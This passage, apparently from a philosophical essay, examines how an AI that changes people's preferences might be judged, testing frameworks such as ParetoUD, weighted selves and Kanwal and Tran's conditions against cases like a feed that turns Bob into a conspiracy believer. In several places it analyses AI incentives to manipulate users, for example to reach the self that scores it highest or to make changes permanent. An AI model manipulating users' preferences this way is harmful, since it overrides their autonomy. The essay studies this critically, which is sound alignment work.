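Public policy has a similar problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the *nudge*, a small change in how choices are arranged, such as putting salads before burgers on a menu, that steers people without forbidding anything. To keep nudges from being used to justify managing people, Sunstein asks whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves".

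The test works well when people have clear preferences in advance. A sign directing travellers to their gate, for example, passes easily. The test can also handle some self-control problems, where people agree that they want help. It works less well when the nudge produces the preference used to judge it. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who starts on a cheap health plan with limited cover because it is the default, and prefers it. If the default had been a more generous plan, she might have preferred that one just as sincerely.

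According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Sunstein held in a 2019 paper that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own judgement. Bob's feed passes this test, since converted Bob gives it 100 at every step. But a feed that didn't convert him would pass too, because unconverted Bob would be content with his 10.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that for some life-changing decisions the criterion has no unique answer, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that measures of welfare might decide between the options, despite serious doubts about whether we can compare such different lives on one scale. For an AI, this would mean checking whether converted Bob sleeps worse, loses friends or spends his savings on survival gear. These checks are reasonable, but if Bob says that none of this matters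 beside knowing the truth, a developer who counts it against the feed is substituting someone else's judgement for his.

### Changes that nobody can assess in advance

Paul's own work suggests why the informed, uninfluenced self may be impossible to construct, even in imagination. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone, using definitions quoted in Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015). An epistemic transformation teaches a person something they couldn't have learned without having that kind of experience. A personal transformation changes their point of view enough to revise their core preferences or how they experience being themselves. Falling in love for the first time, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, can do both.

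Someone facing a transformative experience can't work out its value beforehand, because they don't know what it is like or what they will care about afterwards. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that this limits how informed, rational and authentic people's plans can be. It also creates a dilemma for reflective endorsement, because the person isn't fully informed before the experience, and afterwards they may already hold the new preferences and so no longer be a neutral judge of them.

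David Sobel raised a related difficulty for full-information theories in 1994. To compare several possible lives, an ideal judge would need to know what living each one is like. If the judge lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect how the later ones feel. If the judge forgets each life before starting the next, the judge won't remember them all well enough to compare them at the end.

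This is a serious objection to the ideal judge, but it matters much less for many of the changes an AI is likely to cause. Diana has been energetic before, so she knows roughly what she would be agreeing to. Alice has eaten both salads and burgers. Even Bob can look at people he knows who became conspiracy theorists and decide he doesn't want to become one. He doesn't know what it is like to believe as they do, but he can see that their beliefs are false, which is reason enough to refuse. Paul's argument has more force for someone deciding whether to make a chatbot their closest companion, because they can't know beforehand what that closeness is like, or whether human friends will matter less to them afterwards.

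The AI could offer them statistics. If it had followed ten thousand similar people, it might predict quite accurately that nine in ten would end up satisfied. But people who had never formed such an attachment might be satisfied too, so no one can tell from the figure which of the two lives to want. Paul suggests in the book that a person may choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. That is a reason for a person to choose it for themselves, but it would be a poor reason for an AI to choose it on their behalf, since it would justify converting Bob just to find out who he becomes.

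### Which argument comes first

Most accounts of reflection assume that a person who thought long enough would reach one set of preferences. Armstrong questions this in the blog post *Humans are not agents*. He describes someone who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred but who, every year, will want to live until the next. Satisfying that short-term wish each year would mean living forever.

The person has no settled view about which preference should take priority, so asking them won't resolve the conflict. Armstrong supposes that we control their schedule and must send them to one of two philosophers, one who argues for the long-term preference and one who argues for the short-term ones. The first philosopher they meet convinces them permanently, so we determine what they endorse on reflection by choosing which one they meet first. An AI that learns someone's preferences while helping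 them is often in the same position, because it chooses which questions to raise and when.

More information doesn't solve this, because even if the person meets both philosophers and hears every argument, the order still determines the answer. If Alice heard first from a dietitian and then from a writer on the pleasures of eating, she might end up with different reflective preferences than if she heard from them in the opposite order. Letting her choose the order would respect her wishes, but her choice might depend on how hungry she was.

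A designer could toss a coin for the order, which would prevent the AI from choosing the answer but wouldn't make the result any more Alice's own. Yudkowsky's more cautious proposal was that the AI should treat an unpredictable extrapolation, or one that could produce very different results, as a warning, and act only where the results mostly agreed. If both orders lead Alice to disapprove of being frightened, the assistant can rely on that, even if they leave the burger undecided. But this approach would give the AI no basis for acting in many of the cases where people most want guidance.

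How often this happens is an empirical question, but Armstrong stipulates the answer in the example. Kanwal and Tran cite survey research in which the order of the questions changes people's answers. But those respondents answered quickly, and the effect might wear off if they thought for an hour. To find out, researchers could give people the same arguments in different random orders over several weeks and see whether their views converge. If they did, there would be more reason to defer to reflection on that topic. Convergence wouldn't prove the shared view right, though, because a persuasive enough adviser could lead everyone to the same view whatever the order of the arguments.

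Armstrong imagines such an adviser in another post, *New circumstances, new values?*. Almost everyone thinks there is nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and most think it is wrong to brainwash people into obedience. No human can brainwash someone through such a conversation, but an AI might learn to. People's stated preferences would then give no clear guidance, because they approved of these conversations when brainwashing wasn't possible, and it is hard to tell how much their approval depended on that.

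### Judging how the change came about

If no version of the person can reliably judge the new preferences, a developer could instead evaluate them by how they came about. Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't. On this view, an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor hinder legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out locking in a person's current values, which a ban on influence alone would allow.

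Legitimacy in Ammann's sense depends on procedure, as it often does in politics, where a fairly elected government can still govern badly. In one of her examples, a man suspects that there is more to jazz than he can hear, and goes to concerts until he loves it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because a cult that reveres it uses psychological pressure and drugs on her. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but most people would object only to the second change.

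Ammann proposes that the difference lies in how far people determine the change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. The man could have stayed at home at any time. The example also draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who holds that people can rationally work towards a value they only partly grasp. This partly answers Paul, because although the man couldn't have assessed his love of jazz in advance, he could take one step, see how it felt, and decide whether to take another.

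Ammann considers someone whose recommender system makes them obsessed with jazz, and finds the case unclear. Nobody forced the person to change, but they didn't set out to, and the recommender serves a company's interests and may exploit compulsive habits. Bob's case is similar, except that he didn't want the content in the first place. Diana's case does little better on the procedural test. A trainer that nudges her against her wishes is overriding her, unless she asked for the nudges beforehand and can switch them off. The test therefore supports the popular verdict on her only if we add facts about consent that the original story leaves out.

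Alice's case is harder because she deliberately gave up some of her ability to change course when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests. If self-determination means that she can always change course, the assistant should ignore her instruction, but if it means that she can bind herself, the assistant should refuse her the burger even when she has thought it over. Ammann presents the account as a starting point, and it would need a rule for such commitments.

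Researchers could measure some of this by paying people to stop using a feed for a week, then recording how many manage it and how many of those who wanted to cut down go straight back. That would detect compulsion, but it would miss Bob's problem, since he could stop easily and no longer sees any reason to. To count his case as illegitimate, a researcher would first have to say that exposing him to conspiracy content was an unfair way to change his mind, whereas exposing him to good journalism would have been fair.

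Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, look for such standards outside the individual. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they argue that preferences don't capture enough of what people value, and that an AI should instead meet norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. This explains the difference between Bob and Diana fairly well, since trainers are supposed to push reluctant clients, within limits, but whoever selects people's news isn't supposed to make them believe falsehoods.

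Norms also have a practical advantage, since an auditor can check whether a trainer stopped when its client told it to without knowing what her ideal self would think. But norms are least settled for general assistants, where the problem is worst. A dietitian would talk Alice out of the burger, a waiter would bring it, and a friend might do either. A general assistant plays all these roles, often in the same conversation. And if people negotiate its norms after years of using it, the assistant will have had some influence on what they agree to.

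### Five conditions on influence

Kanwal and Tran turn several of these ideas into constraints that a developer might one day compute. In *Constructive Alignment*, the AI tries to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being, but may use only policies that meet certain conditions. The person's preferences have layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to broad values, and the model records their beliefs separately. Kanwal and Tran set five conditions:

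| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to the course they would take under some baseline policy |
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of preference stays below a set amount |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person has little wish for a readily available alternative to what happened |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |
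| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect the person's preferences don't grow |

They present this as one possible set, and describe the conditions as value choices rather than results.

Bounded influence comes with two limits. If $\pi$ is the AI's policy, $\pi_0$ the baseline policy and $d$ a measure of distance, the gap at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

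The gaps over the whole run may total at most a budget $B$, and no single gap may exceed $\delta_{\max}$. Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control the total influence and the second its speed.

The formulas don't quite do this. Suppose we measure a taste on a scale from 0 to 1, with a budget of 1. If an AI shifts the taste by 0.1 at the first of ten steps and the shift lasts, the gap is 0.1 at every step, which uses the whole budget. The same shift at the last step uses only 0.1. A lasting lesson therefore uses more of the budget than a passing whim, and influencing people late uses less of it than influencing them early.

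The limit on single gaps has a different flaw: it caps the distance from the baseline at each step, however long that distance took to develop. With $\delta_{\max}$ at 0.2, it allows a feed to shift a taste by 0.2 overnight but forbids a tutor from shifting it by 0.3 over ten years. To control speed, the limit should apply to how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

Both limits also compare averages, so they can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose Bob would remain a political moderate if left alone, but a feed is equally likely to turn him into a left-wing or right-wing extremist. On a scale with moderates in the middle, his expected position is the same with or without the feed, so the gap is zero. The strict version of the no-AI baseline would detect the difference because it compares whole distributions.

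Bounded influence is still the easiest of the conditions to connect with existing experiments. Because it uses averages, researchers can estimate the gap by randomly assigning people to the system or the baseline, much as the experiment on X assigned people to feeds. But they have to choose the baseline first. Kanwal and Tran suggest it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If Diana's baseline is no trainer, every nudge that works counts against the budget. If it is a good human trainer, ordinary nudges don't count against it. So the choice of baseline largely determines whether nudging is acceptable.

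The limits also ignore direction, so they treat leading Bob into conspiracy theories the same as leading him an equal distance out of them. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing course includes addiction, discrimination or violence, and that an AI may then need to intervene.

Judging an assistant by the inner coherence of a person's preferences can favour manipulation. When Alice diets, her wish for a burger conflicts with her commitment to her health, and an assistant that keeps encouraging her to diet prolongs the conflict. If it soothes her instead, she cares less about the commitment and the conflict disappears. Kanwal and Tran would rather bring everyday choices into line with deeper commitments than the reverse, but their formula only adds up how much the layers disagree. A developer who wants the assistant to put Alice's health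 first has to add a rule that her deeper commitments take priority. This rule would help Alice, but it would also protect the beliefs Bob was converted to, once they had become part of his identity.

One seemingly easy way to measure reflective endorsement is for the AI or its developer to ask people at the end whether they would have preferred something else. Kanwal and Tran judge by the preferences the person has at that point, so Bob, once converted, approves of the feed. They mention asking over a longer period instead, which would help if Bob had doubts at some stage, but not if the feed converted him at the start.

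Kanwal and Tran give no formula for empowerment under uncertainty. In other research, *empowerment* usually means how strongly someone's actions affect what happens next, so it counts the futures a person can still reach. The condition has sensible results for Alice's assistant, which can't be sure which of her wishes to follow. One burger or one refusal leaves nearly all her options open, so neither matters much. A year spent soothing her closes off more, because she may never again take her health seriously enough to reconsider. But the person also has to be able to want those futures. Converted Bob could cancel his feed tomorrow, so counting his available actions would reveal no loss. The count would also have to include the views he could still come to hold, and for that the developer would need to model how he might change his mind.

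Bob and Diana differ most clearly in epistemic integrity. A developer who can check whether a belief is true can score it without knowing what anyone prefers. One method Kanwal and Tran suggest is the Brier score, which for a single claim is the squared difference between the person's probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If Bob gave a false theory a 5 per cent chance before using the feed and gives it 90 per cent afterwards, his error has risen from 0.0025 to 0.81. Diana's error need not rise like this. Some preferences depend on such errors. Kanwal and Tran report from their own earlier research that students' preferences about education changed when researchers corrected their mistaken ideas about it.

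The formula also needs a repair here, because it requires that the expected error in each relevant belief not rise from one step to the next, whatever the cause. If Bob's brother is about to mislead him and the AI can't prevent it, no policy is acceptable under the formula, even doing nothing. Comparing Bob's errors with those he would have made without the AI would solve this, and would make the condition much more useful than a general limit on preference change.

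The epistemic integrity test covers only facts, as Kanwal and Tran intend, and they urge caution where the evidence is thin. The chatbots in the defence-spending experiment relied on framing rather than false claims. A chatbot like them could pass the test and still change what people want. An assistant could also change what Alice wants without saying anything false, by talking about her long life on some days and the shortness of life on others.

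## Requiring or weighing agreement between earlier and later selves

Initial preferences, no-AI preferences and reflective preferences are each the preferences of one version of the person. A designer who can't decide which version should determine what the AI does could use them all. Philosophers often call these versions *selves*, without meaning that they are literally different people. The AI could act only where all the selves agree, or it could score its options by each self's preferences and add up the scores, giving each self a weight.

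### A rule of unanimity

Carroll and colleagues developed a unanimity rule, which they call ParetoUD. The "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which a policy $\pi$ has if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over the whole run, as scored by the reward function $R_\theta$. The policy must score at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Inaction always passes this test, so the test alone would allow an AI that never does anything. The rule therefore also requires *Pareto efficiency*, a concept from economics, which means that no other policy would be better for one self without being worse for another.

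Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could talk Taylor into either career, and Taylor would then prefer that one. All three possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. With numbers invented to fit this description:

| Who judges | Stays stuck | Becomes a cook | Becomes a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
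| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Both careers are better than staying stuck by every score, so the AI may persuade Taylor to pursue either. The strict version of the no-AI baseline would leave Taylor stuck, even though every self would welcome the AI's influence.

ParetoUD doesn't determine which career Taylor should choose. Both options are efficient, because moving from cooking to teaching would be a loss for Taylor the cook, and moving the other way would be a loss for Taylor the teacher. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later research could look for a fair way to divide the gains among the selves. Without one, a developer who took money from a cookery school could have the AI recommend cooking every time and still comply with ParetoUD.

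The rule has an advantage over adding up scores because it never compares one self's scores with another's. If Taylor the cook multiplied all their scores by a thousand, the same policies would pass.

### When only inaction passes

Compared with inaction, each conspiracy item lowers unconverted Bob's total by 110, so a single item fails the test. Even a one in a thousand chance of an item fails, because it lowers his expected total. Converted Bob would gain 200 from each item, but no gain to him can make up for a loss to his unconverted self, so only inaction passes.

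That is a good result for Bob, but Diana's case has the same numbers, so her trainer is never allowed to nudge her. Derek's assistant isn't allowed to encourage him to write poetry either, because the poet he would become would object. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is very conservative, and add that if only inaction passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. This is sensible advice about Bob's feed, but it seems too strict for personal trainers, since most of their clients know they will sometimes resent being pushed.

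ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks like manipulation. It selects the policy of making Charlie anxious so that he drinks more water, which Carroll and colleagues label hard to assess. Calm Charlie prefers drinking two units a day to one, and so do the anxious Charlies, who aim for three or four. Worry lowers an anxious Charlie's scores for both outcomes by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one he prefers. The comparison leaves out whether any Charlie would rather be calm, because reward functions in a DR-MDP don't separately score the change from one self to another.

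### Who gets a veto

Suppose Bob's feed has a third option, showing him local news. This leaves him unconverted, and he scores it at 15, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Converted Bob believes the local paper is part of the conspiracy, so he scores local news at −101, compared with −100 for doing nothing. The feed then can't show Bob local news, even though he would like it and seeing it would not turn him into the converted Bob who objects.

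Converted Bob has this veto because he is *reachable*, meaning that at least one policy, even one nobody would use, would give him some chance of existing. He has it however little he loses and however much everyone else gains. A more persuasive AI could turn Bob into more kinds of people, and each of them would have a veto too. As an AI became better at changing people, ParetoUD would therefore tend to allow it to do less, even if it didn't intend to change anyone.

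In practice, developers would have to draw up the list of selves. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning the possible reward functions from a large, varied group of people. This assumes that people in the same condition want the same things and change in the same ways. The most extreme person in the group could then have a veto over what the AI does for everyone else.

If developers removed converted Bob from the list because only manipulation would produce him, they would be deciding which influence is legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues designed the rule so that nobody would have to decide that. Removing only the unlikely selves doesn't avoid that decision either, since how likely converted Bob is depends on what the feed does. To ignore very small losses instead, developers would need to know how much a loss of 1 means to converted Bob, and the rule would lose its advantage of not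 comparing selves.

### Giving each self a weight

If no self has a veto, the AI needs a way to weigh one self's losses against another's gains. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) summarizes a view Pettigrew defended in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He treats a person as a group whose members live one after another. In his view, the self making a decision should use a weighted average of the utilities of the past, present and future selves. A utility is a number for how much a self values an outcome.

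His main example is a person deciding whether to adopt a child. At present they value their close friends and their work at an evening club for disabled adults, and they prefer that life to being a parent. If they adopted, they would come to love the child and prefer being a parent. With constructed numbers:

| Who judges | Doesn't adopt | Adopts |
|---|---|---|
| The person now | 8 | 3 |
| The parent they would become | 2 | 10 |

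Pettigrew counts only those future selves who would exist if the person made the choice in question. If they don't adopt, their later self keeps the present values, so the average is 8 whatever the weights. If they do adopt and the present self has weight $w$, the average is

$$3w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 7w$$

With equal weights, adopting scores 6.5, so they shouldn't adopt. If the present self's weight falls to 0.2, adopting scores 8.6 and they should. The answer changes when the present self has two-sevenths of the weight, or about 29 per cent.

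So the weights can settle the matter, but it is hard to say what they should be. In his essay, Pettigrew asks but does not answer whether the self who is deciding should get extra weight, whether every self must get some, and whether this includes past selves. A person choosing for themselves might reasonably answer these questions by feel, but a developer would have to build an answer into a product, perhaps for millions of people who would answer differently.

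### Temptation

Weighting works best when a change of mind is brief. Pettigrew describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media. They know that once they log on they will want to stay for thirty, and that afterwards they will wish they had stayed for five. If they follow their preferences at each moment, they log on and stay for thirty minutes, which is the outcome they like least both before and after.

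Decision theorists have suggested several solutions. A person who predicts their own weakness can stay offline, but then they miss the five minutes they wanted. They can pay for an app that logs them off after five minutes. Alice's instruction to her assistant was a similar precaution. Or they can make a plan at one o'clock and resolve to follow it. Pettigrew objects that if people always had to follow such plans, someone who planned their whole life could never act on new preferences.

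On the group view, each self takes the others into account. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the selves before and after the temptation score five minutes at 10 and thirty minutes at 2, while the tempted self scores them at 4 and 10. If the tempted self has weight $w$ and the other selves share the rest, the weighted average is $10 - 6w$ for five minutes and $2 + 8w$ for thirty. Staying for thirty minutes wins only if the tempted self has more than four-sevenths of the weight, which is a large share for a self that exists for only half an hour.

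A person might agree with this calculation and ignore it five minutes later. An assistant isn't tempted, so it could still go by the average and log them off. In Alice's case, it could treat a craving that usually passes within an hour differently from a lasting decision that the diet isn't worth it. An assistant that used only her initial preferences couldn't make this distinction, because it would give no weight to either.

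But Pettigrew points out that if each self is entitled to make its own choices, the app reduces the tempted self's autonomy by logging it off. If the entitlement belongs to the whole person, the app may make that person more autonomous. He also observes that most people side with the earlier self when the later one is tempted, but are less inclined to when the change is deep and lasting, as with adoption.

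This makes it natural to weight selves by how long they last. But weighting by duration would give an AI an incentive to make changes permanent. If a feed converted Bob for an afternoon, his converted self would get little weight, but if the conversion lasted forty years, that self would get most of the weight, and the duration alone could justify the conversion.

### What the selves must have in common

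Like current-preference scoring, a weighted average assumes that different selves' scores are comparable. How comparable they must be depends on whether the same selves count for every option.

Suppose both Bobs always count, whichever of them exists. Each conspiracy item lowers unconverted Bob's score by 110 and raises converted Bob's by 200, so the feed does nothing only if unconverted Bob has more than about 65 per cent of the weight. If converted Bob's scores doubled, unconverted Bob would need about 78 per cent. Doubling one self's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight, so choosing sensible weights requires first knowing that a difference of one point means as much to one Bob as to the other. Adding 50 to all of converted Bob's scores would not change the feed's choice, because it would raise every option equally.

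If the AI counts only the selves who would exist, as in Pettigrew's version, it also needs to know where each self's scale begins. Suppose the parent in the adoption example adds 4 to both scores, giving 6 for not adopting and 14 for adopting. With equal weights, the average for adopting rises to 8.5 while the average for not adopting stays at 8, so the person should adopt, even though the parent's preference for adopting is no stronger than before.

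Even with perfect measurement, the result would depend heavily on which selves count. With the original numbers and equal weights, not adopting won by 8 to 6.5. If the parent's opinion of the childless life also counted, not adopting would average only 5 and adopting would win. Counting that opinion gives weight to someone who will never exist if the person doesn't adopt. Counting the parent only when scoring adoption gives adoption credit for producing someone who is pleased about it.

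That credit can outweigh the wishes of every self. In an earlier example from Carroll and colleagues, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and interference at 0. After the AI interferes, the person scores inaction at 25 and interference at 20. Both selves prefer inaction. But if only the selves who would exist count, and count equally, inaction gets 5 and interference gets 10, the average of 0 and 20, so the AI should interfere. Current-preference scoring also favors interference. Over ten steps, an AI that interferes at the first nine gets 185, compared with 50 for leaving the person alone.

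Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect the person's autonomy when all of their selves agree, which seems right. The earlier and later selves would both rather the AI stopped, so arguing that the AI did the person a favour by producing a much happier later self relies on a judgement about happiness that neither self makes.

Giving both selves fixed weights for every option avoids this result, since an average with fixed weights can't go against a preference that all the selves share. But the designer then has to assign weights to selves who may never exist and, as with ParetoUD, decide which selves to include. This is more difficult for an AI than for a person considering adoption, because most people face few decisions that would change them so deeply. A system that talks with someone every day might be able to produce many different selves, and if its score depends on how pleased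 they are, it has an incentive to look for the self that gives the highest score.

### Preferences created against a person's wishes

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined in 2006 being offered a pill that would replace all his desires. He is married, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. After taking the pill, he would care only about things like casual sex, mindless work and watching television, but his desires would be better satisfied over his lifetime. If total satisfaction is what matters, he should take the pill, and if he refused, he would apparently be better off if someone gave it to him secretly.

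Parfit gives a similar example in which someone injects you with an addictive drug and guarantees you a free supply for life. Every morning you have an intense desire for another dose, and you satisfy it at once. The drug is neither pleasant nor painful. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires, the person who made you an addict has benefited you, because thousands of strong, satisfied desires outweigh your wish not to be addicted. On the same theory, a feed that creates a craving for its content and then supplies it would also benefit its users.

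An asymmetric view rejects this kind of sum and holds that preferences created against someone's wishes can't outweigh those they already had, or would have had anyway. If Arneson never takes the pill, he never has the new desires, so they can't go unsatisfied, but if somebody makes him take it, the desires he already had do go unsatisfied. Some philosophers call such views *preference-affecting*, because they count it as good to satisfy the preferences people have, but not to create new ones in order to satisfy them.

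On this view, the enjoyment Bob would get from conspiracy content after a conversion he didn't want doesn't count in his feed's favour. A designer can still count dissatisfaction that the AI creates. If an assistant's encouragement would turn Derek into a miserable poet, his misery is then a reason not to encourage him. If he opposed the change but would end up pleased with it, his contentment would not be a reason to encourage him. Initial-preference scoring ignores both the later misery and the later contentment.

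A problem with this view is that it gives no weight to how good the new life would be. If tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, the pleasure she would take in exercise can't count in favour of nudging her, even if a week of mild annoyance would lead to forty active years. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a teenager who hates reading and could come to love it. A compromise would let created preferences count once the gain is large enough, but this would again allow an AI to convert someone who doesn't want to change, provided they would be pleased enough afterwards.

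It is also unclear what the AI should do once the change has happened. Suppose someone has already given Arneson the pill, he is happy with his new life, and an AI could reverse the effect. If only his current preferences count, the AI should leave him alone, and whoever gave him the pill has succeeded. If only the preferences he would have had without the pill count, the AI should perhaps change him back against his will. He would be grateful afterwards, but he is also satisfied now. Another version counts only preferences that will exist whatever the AI does next. Whether his new preferences count then depends on how permanent the change is, which favours manipulators who make their changes hard to reverse.

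The same reasoning, applied to whole lives, implies that the happiness of possible future people is no reason to create them. Some philosophers accept this, but many find it hard to believe. A designer could accept the asymmetry for preferences and reject it for people, but would have to explain why the two cases differ.

### Judging a life by something other than preferences

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Alex Voorhoeve concludes that the problem is measuring welfare by preferences at all. He argues against another of Arneson's ideas, that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the self-interested preferences they would have after ideal, fully informed deliberation. Voorhoeve wants a public standard of welfare that a society could use for questions of justice even though its members disagree about the good life. Everyone should be able to recognize their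 own aims in the standard, as far as is reasonable, and it shouldn't treat any one view of the good life as superior.

He distinguishes two kinds of preference. *Limited preferences* rank situations while the person's values stay the same. *Extended preferences* also rank the values themselves, so they cover what kind of person someone wants to be. A change in limited preferences needn't cause trouble. Someone who cares only about pleasure may book a fish restaurant for her birthday but prefer steak by the time it comes. She can still judge both meals by how much she would enjoy them. Trouble arises when people change their minds about which values to have.

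His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would then have a banker's values. To score these lives, Voorhoeve sets the best life by a given set of values at 1 and the worst at 0, and uses gambles to place the others in between. If Paul thinks his present life is just as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, it scores 0.8:

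| Who judges | Struggling artist with an artist's values | Successful banker with a banker's values |
|---|---|---|
| Paul as an artist | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Paul as a banker | not given | 1 |

If we judge each life by the values Paul has while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. By this measure, a push into banking would be more valuable to him than help in keeping his love of art, because a banker's values are easier to satisfy. The measure leaves out most people's strong interest in shaping their own values. Voorhoeve points out that being committed to a friend or a cause includes wanting to go on caring about them.

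If we judge both lives by the artist's values instead, becoming a banker lowers Paul's welfare to 0.3. But suppose he becomes a banker anyway, considers it the best life he could have, and then gets a chance to become an artist again. This measure implies that he would benefit from changing back, even though he would regard it as a disaster and no longer holds the artist's values.

A compromise has some of both faults. Suppose Paul is an artist for 30 years and then a banker for 10, and each set of values counts in proportion to the years he held it. The banker's life averages $0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.475$. Even if Paul the banker scored the artist's life at 0, that life would still average higher, at 0.6. As Voorhoeve says, this measure would count evening classes that revived Paul's love of art as an improvement in his welfare, although he now sees no value in them.

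This objection to Pettigrew's weights is serious but not decisive. A compromise between selves will always disappoint some of them, as Pettigrew could reply. Voorhoeve says only that every preference-based measure *seems* to have significant drawbacks, and he doesn't examine them all. He also sets aside changes that result from coercion or from damage to a person's ability to think, where he allows that the earlier preferences may be the right ones to use. His argument therefore applies more directly to Alice after she has read good medical evidence than to Bob after his feed has changed his preferences.

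Voorhoeve suggests a list of goods that people with very different values can recognize as important. Some are broad, such as developing one's abilities, living as one wants with family and friends, finding satisfaction in work and succeeding in one's main projects. Others are more specific, such as health, leisure and wealth. He also includes whatever generally helps people to keep or develop the values they want to have. Like ParetoUD, the list relies on agreement, but agreement about what matters in a life is much easier to find than agreement about what an AI should do. Both Bobs probably value their health and their friends, even though they don't agree on any item in the feed.

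Such a list would remove some of an AI's incentive to change people. Alice's assistant can't improve her health by persuading her not to worry about it. But several of the goods depend on what a person wants. If the assistant convinced her to expect less from her friends, or to give up an ambitious project for an easy one, she might live more as she wanted and succeed more often. A developer would have to measure those goods in a way that didn't reward lowering her expectations, and might then overrule Alice about what counts as success.

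The usual objection to any such list is that it overrides people's own views of their good by applying the same goods with the same weights to everyone. Derek might gladly give up his health and leisure for poetry, but this would be a loss according to the list, whatever he said. Voorhoeve replies that the objection assumes some other measure fully respects each person's view of their own good. He argues that no preference-based measure does, because people's extended preferences can change. A list that people with many different values can accept may be as close as we can get to such a measure.

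The reply is stronger for people who change than for those who don't. If someone has wanted the same kind of life for forty years and will go on wanting it, their preferences are clear, and following a list that conflicts with them would override them. Voorhoeve was also proposing a standard for a whole society, which needs a common measure to compare its members. An assistant that serves only Alice has less need of one. To decide whether she should have the burger, it would also have to know how much her health matters compared with her pleasure, and Voorhoeve doesn't give weights for the goods on his list. If the assistant takes the weights from Alice, it again has to choose which Alice to ask, and it can again gain by changing her answer.
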